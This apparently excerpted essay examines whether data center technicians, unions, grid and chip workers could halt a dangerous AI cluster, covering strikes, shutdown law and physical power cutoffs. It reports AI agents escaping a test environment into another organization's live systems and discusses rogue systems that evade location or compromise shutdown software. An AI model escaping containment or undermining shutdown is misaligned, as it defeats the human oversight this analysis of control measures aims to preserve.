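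Testing a cluster for adequacy requires a time limit. At the cautious failure rate, the reference cluster would average about 57 percent of its capacity over a year without repairs, provided the power and cooling held. That is well above zero only because people had recently installed working hardware. A fair test would have to outlast the servers, perhaps running for ten years. No cluster could pass it today, because no robot has been shown to repair a liquid-cooled AI server from start to finish, let alone replace pumps and install new racks.

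This is still much easier to reach than production adequacy. Robots would have to master the work in one kind of building, which the owner could redesign to suit them, while people elsewhere kept making chips and generating power. Site technicians could therefore lose their leverage years before miners, chipmakers and grid workers do.

The time limit also matters for parity. Without automatic controls, a dense rack can overheat in under a minute, while the reference cluster might lose only a tenth of its servers in a month without repairs. Machines are already more important than staff over a few minutes, although most of these controls are ordinary software, not AI, and people are still essential over several years. As for supremacy, Microsoft's sealed servers on the seabed failed less often than those on land, but nobody knows how much of the difference came from keeping people out.

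### What a technician can notice

A soldier ordered to fire on a crowd can see what the order means, but a technician who gets a ticket to reseat a network card can't tell from the work whether the server is training a medical model or running a system that has escaped its developers' control. Software such as Google's HardwareDx often chooses the repair, and a contractor like Equinix lets its staff handle the hardware but not access the customer's data.

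Facilities staff see the building's power use, temperatures and alarms. Equinix's job advertisement *Facilities Maintenance Engineer* lists duties such as responding to alarms, following written procedures and managing permits to work, which are formal approvals for hazardous jobs. These staff might notice that a hall was drawing far more power than usual, but they would have no way to tell whether the cause was an ordinary new training run or a dangerous one.

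Technicians don't have to discover the danger themselves, because somebody else could warn them. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke and Rosenbacke, 2026) describes how AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke out of their test environment and reached another organization's live systems. Technicians could learn of such an incident from the news or from a colleague who works on the software.

Technicians would still need to know which machines to stop. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) considers it fairly straightforward to shut down AI systems that remain inside data centers, but warns that finding a rogue system could be very difficult or effectively impossible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that a shutdown must not create a greater hazard, as it could if hospitals or other essential services depend on the same computers. A technician at one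 site usually can't judge where a rogue system is running or whether shutting it down would be more dangerous.

### Who may switch a cluster off

Rosenbacke and Rosenbacke consider a system under control only if someone can spot serious trouble, object to the decision behind it, halt the system and undo the results. That person must also stand to lose something by doing nothing. Technicians meet few of these conditions. Some can physically stop the equipment, but they can't see the problem or undo what a model has already done elsewhere.

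Technicians shut computers down in physical emergencies. Staff at Brookhaven and at Microsoft's Sydney site did so when the cooling failed, and Equinix's federal contract lets the company suspend service to hazardous equipment. These powers protect the building and its equipment but don't authorize a technician to stop a model because of how it behaves.

Managers normally decide whether to switch off a training run, and they may work for a different company than the technicians. At Abilene, an Oracle technician who switched off one of OpenAI's training runs without permission could lose their job and might expose Oracle to a claim from OpenAI.

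US law has not filled this gap. *The Law of Stop* (2026) examines two proposals. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have required developers of certain models, and in some cases the operators of computing clusters, to be able to shut them down. The federal AI Kill Switch Act, which Congress has not enacted, would direct the Secretary of Homeland Security to require similar shutdown abilities and let the secretary order their use after a serious incident. Neither proposal expressly covers the power supply.

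*The Law of Stop* also notes that one party can have the authority to stop a system while another has the ability to do so. This suggests a more realistic role for technicians, who could carry out a shutdown ordered by a regulator or a court even if the software no longer responded to its owners. Rosenbacke and Rosenbacke call for supervisors with the authority to stop a system. If every shift at a data center had such a supervisor, technicians would know whose order to follow.

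### Whether workers would refuse together

In 2024, facilities engineers at Meta's data center in Clonee, Ireland, made one of the few documented strike threats by data center technicians. Their rota had changed from a six-week to a four-week cycle, giving them more night and weekend shifts. Their union, Connect, planned a 24-hour stoppage after a vote of roughly three to one in favor. Meta said that few workers were involved and that it had plans to keep the site running normally, according to The Irish Times' *Accusation of ‘union-busting’ denied in Meta data centre dispute* (2024).

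The strike never took place. Connect said Meta had told the engineers that it could outsource their jobs, which Meta denied. Support for the strike fell away, and the union deferred it and took the dispute to Ireland's Labour Court, according to The Irish Times' *Stoppage at Meta data centre deferred as union seeks Labour Court engagement* (2024).

The Labour Court's *Recommendation No. LCR23184* almost certainly concerns the same dispute. It names the employer as Runways Information Services, but the union, job title and change of rota match. The case covered 21 engineers, enough to keep about four people on duty at all hours. The employer declined to attend the hearing in September 2025, and the court made no recommendation about the shifts. RTÉ's *'Small number' of redundancies at Meta data centre in Co Meath* reports that Meta had meanwhile planned to cut 14 jobs at Clonee, but it doesn't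 specify which jobs or connect the cuts to the dispute.

Even a complete 24-hour strike might have changed little. At the reference cluster, one day without server repairs would leave about 44 of the 12,500 servers broken. A strike by facilities staff is riskier for the owner, but even if unstaffed sites have ten times as many outages, as guessed earlier, the chance of an outage on any given day is still below 1 percent.

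Contract workers have less security. BloombergQuint's *Google Promises Not to Muzzle Staff on Pay, Settling Labor Case* describes a union complaint that management at a Google data center in South Carolina forbade workers to discuss their pay and suspended a technician, Shannon Wait, for speaking up. A later settlement canceled the suspension and required Google and its contractor Modis to post notices of workers' right to organize, according to the Alphabet Workers Union's *Google, Modis Must Post Notices Informing Workers of Rights* (2021). In 2026, a contractor planned to lay off 66 non-union workers at an Oregon data center with links to Meta (Ziegler, 2026, *Prineville data center with connection to Meta will lay off 66*).

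Guards have shown that large strikes are possible. In September 2026, thousands of contract guards in California walked out over pay and benefits, according to KQED's *Bay Area Security Workers Guarding Big Tech Offices Strike*. But they guarded offices, where work can continue elsewhere during a strike, while data center repairs have to be done on site. A month before the strike, Anthropic had told its San Francisco staff to work from home because guards might strike, Maxwell (2026) reported in *Anthropic Tells Staff to Work From Home*.

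None of these disputes was about what an AI system was doing, and there seems to be no public case of technicians refusing to maintain a cluster because of its AI's behavior. The engineers who run the software are more likely to notice a problem, but KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* describes Silicon Valley's office workers as largely detached from organized labor. People who have never joined a union might unite over a sudden, obvious danger, but probably not over a disputed warning about a profitable model.

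### Unions and new data centers

Unions disagree about AI. *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (Bomey, 2026) reports that electricians' and plumbers' unions have joined OpenAI and the investment firm Blackstone to fight moratoriums on data center construction. The Teamsters, who represent many drivers, want human safety operators in self-driving vehicles.

Construction workers could delay new sites, but many union leaders want the work. Labor Notes' *On Data Centers, Construction Unions Inch Toward Compromise* (2026) describes deals in which AI companies pay for apprenticeships and hire more union members, while union officers encourage members to support projects at public hearings. Some members complain of 58-hour weeks and poor training. Union membership in the building trades has also fallen to 11 percent, from 80 percent at the end of World War II, according to organizer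 Stephen Lerner in Portside's *It’s Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (2026).

Local opposition has been more effective. Labor Notes reports that five states have suspended approval of new data centers and that about 700 cities and counties have passed bans or pauses. These measures can limit how much computing power AI companies add, but they don't stop the clusters that are already running.

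### How quickly an owner could replace them

If the reference cluster's full-service crew of 39 lost a third of its members, the remaining 26 could still limit server losses to 10 percent over a year. Four people could keep the cluster running for a month if they lived on site and had the right skills. A refusal to work therefore has to be nearly unanimous to have a quick effect, and the owner needs to win over only a few people to avoid one.

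The owner could also bring in managers, contractors or technicians from its other sites. Novices could do many server repairs by following instructions from software. US law generally lets employers permanently replace workers who strike over pay, and it might not protect workers who walk out over how a customer uses the computers.

Striking workers would have some leverage because qualified electricians and cooling technicians are scarce, and a replacement who doesn't know the plant could cause an outage. A strike would hurt a company with one site more than one with dozens. It could also slow a large training run before it stopped the cluster, since the spare servers might last only four or five days. But the owner could continue with a smaller run while it looked for replacement workers.

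### Whether the supply chain or the power supply is a stronger check

Even if the site crew is a weak check, the tens of millions of people whose work supports the site may be a much stronger one. No company could quickly replace a country's grid operators or the specialists in an advanced chip factory. But control takes more than numbers. It depends on whether a particular group can refuse to work as a group and how soon its absence would cause problems.

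Grid workers could stop a cluster quickly, but a general grid strike would also cut off homes and hospitals. A refusal by chipmakers would do less immediate harm to the public, but existing clusters could run for years on the chips they have. Suppliers of specialized equipment fall somewhere between the two. Workers at SPX Cooling Technologies won their first contract in under six months after a series of strikes, compared with a US average of 465 days, according to *Workers at SPX Cooling Technologies organize for change*, published by their union, SMART. The union attributes the quick contract partly to the workers' position in the data center economy. It has an interest in saying so, but the case suggests that workers at a small factory can have more leverage than a much larger group that is easier to replace.

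Cutting the power is faster than any of these and needs fewer people to agree. An owner who wants to stop a cluster can order its staff to cut the power, and a government with the legal authority can order the owner or the utility to do it, so neither needs a strike. Technicians' willingness to refuse matters mainly when the owner wants to keep a dangerous system running, which is also when the owner has the strongest reason to replace them.

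Owners can order a shutdown, but they may wait too long because they lose money whenever a cluster stops. They also depend on people who will carry out the order. As long as technicians can reach the electrical equipment, they can shut a cluster down without relying on software that the AI system might have compromised. A fully robotic site would lose that safeguard unless its designers kept a shutdown control that people could operate without the robots or the network.
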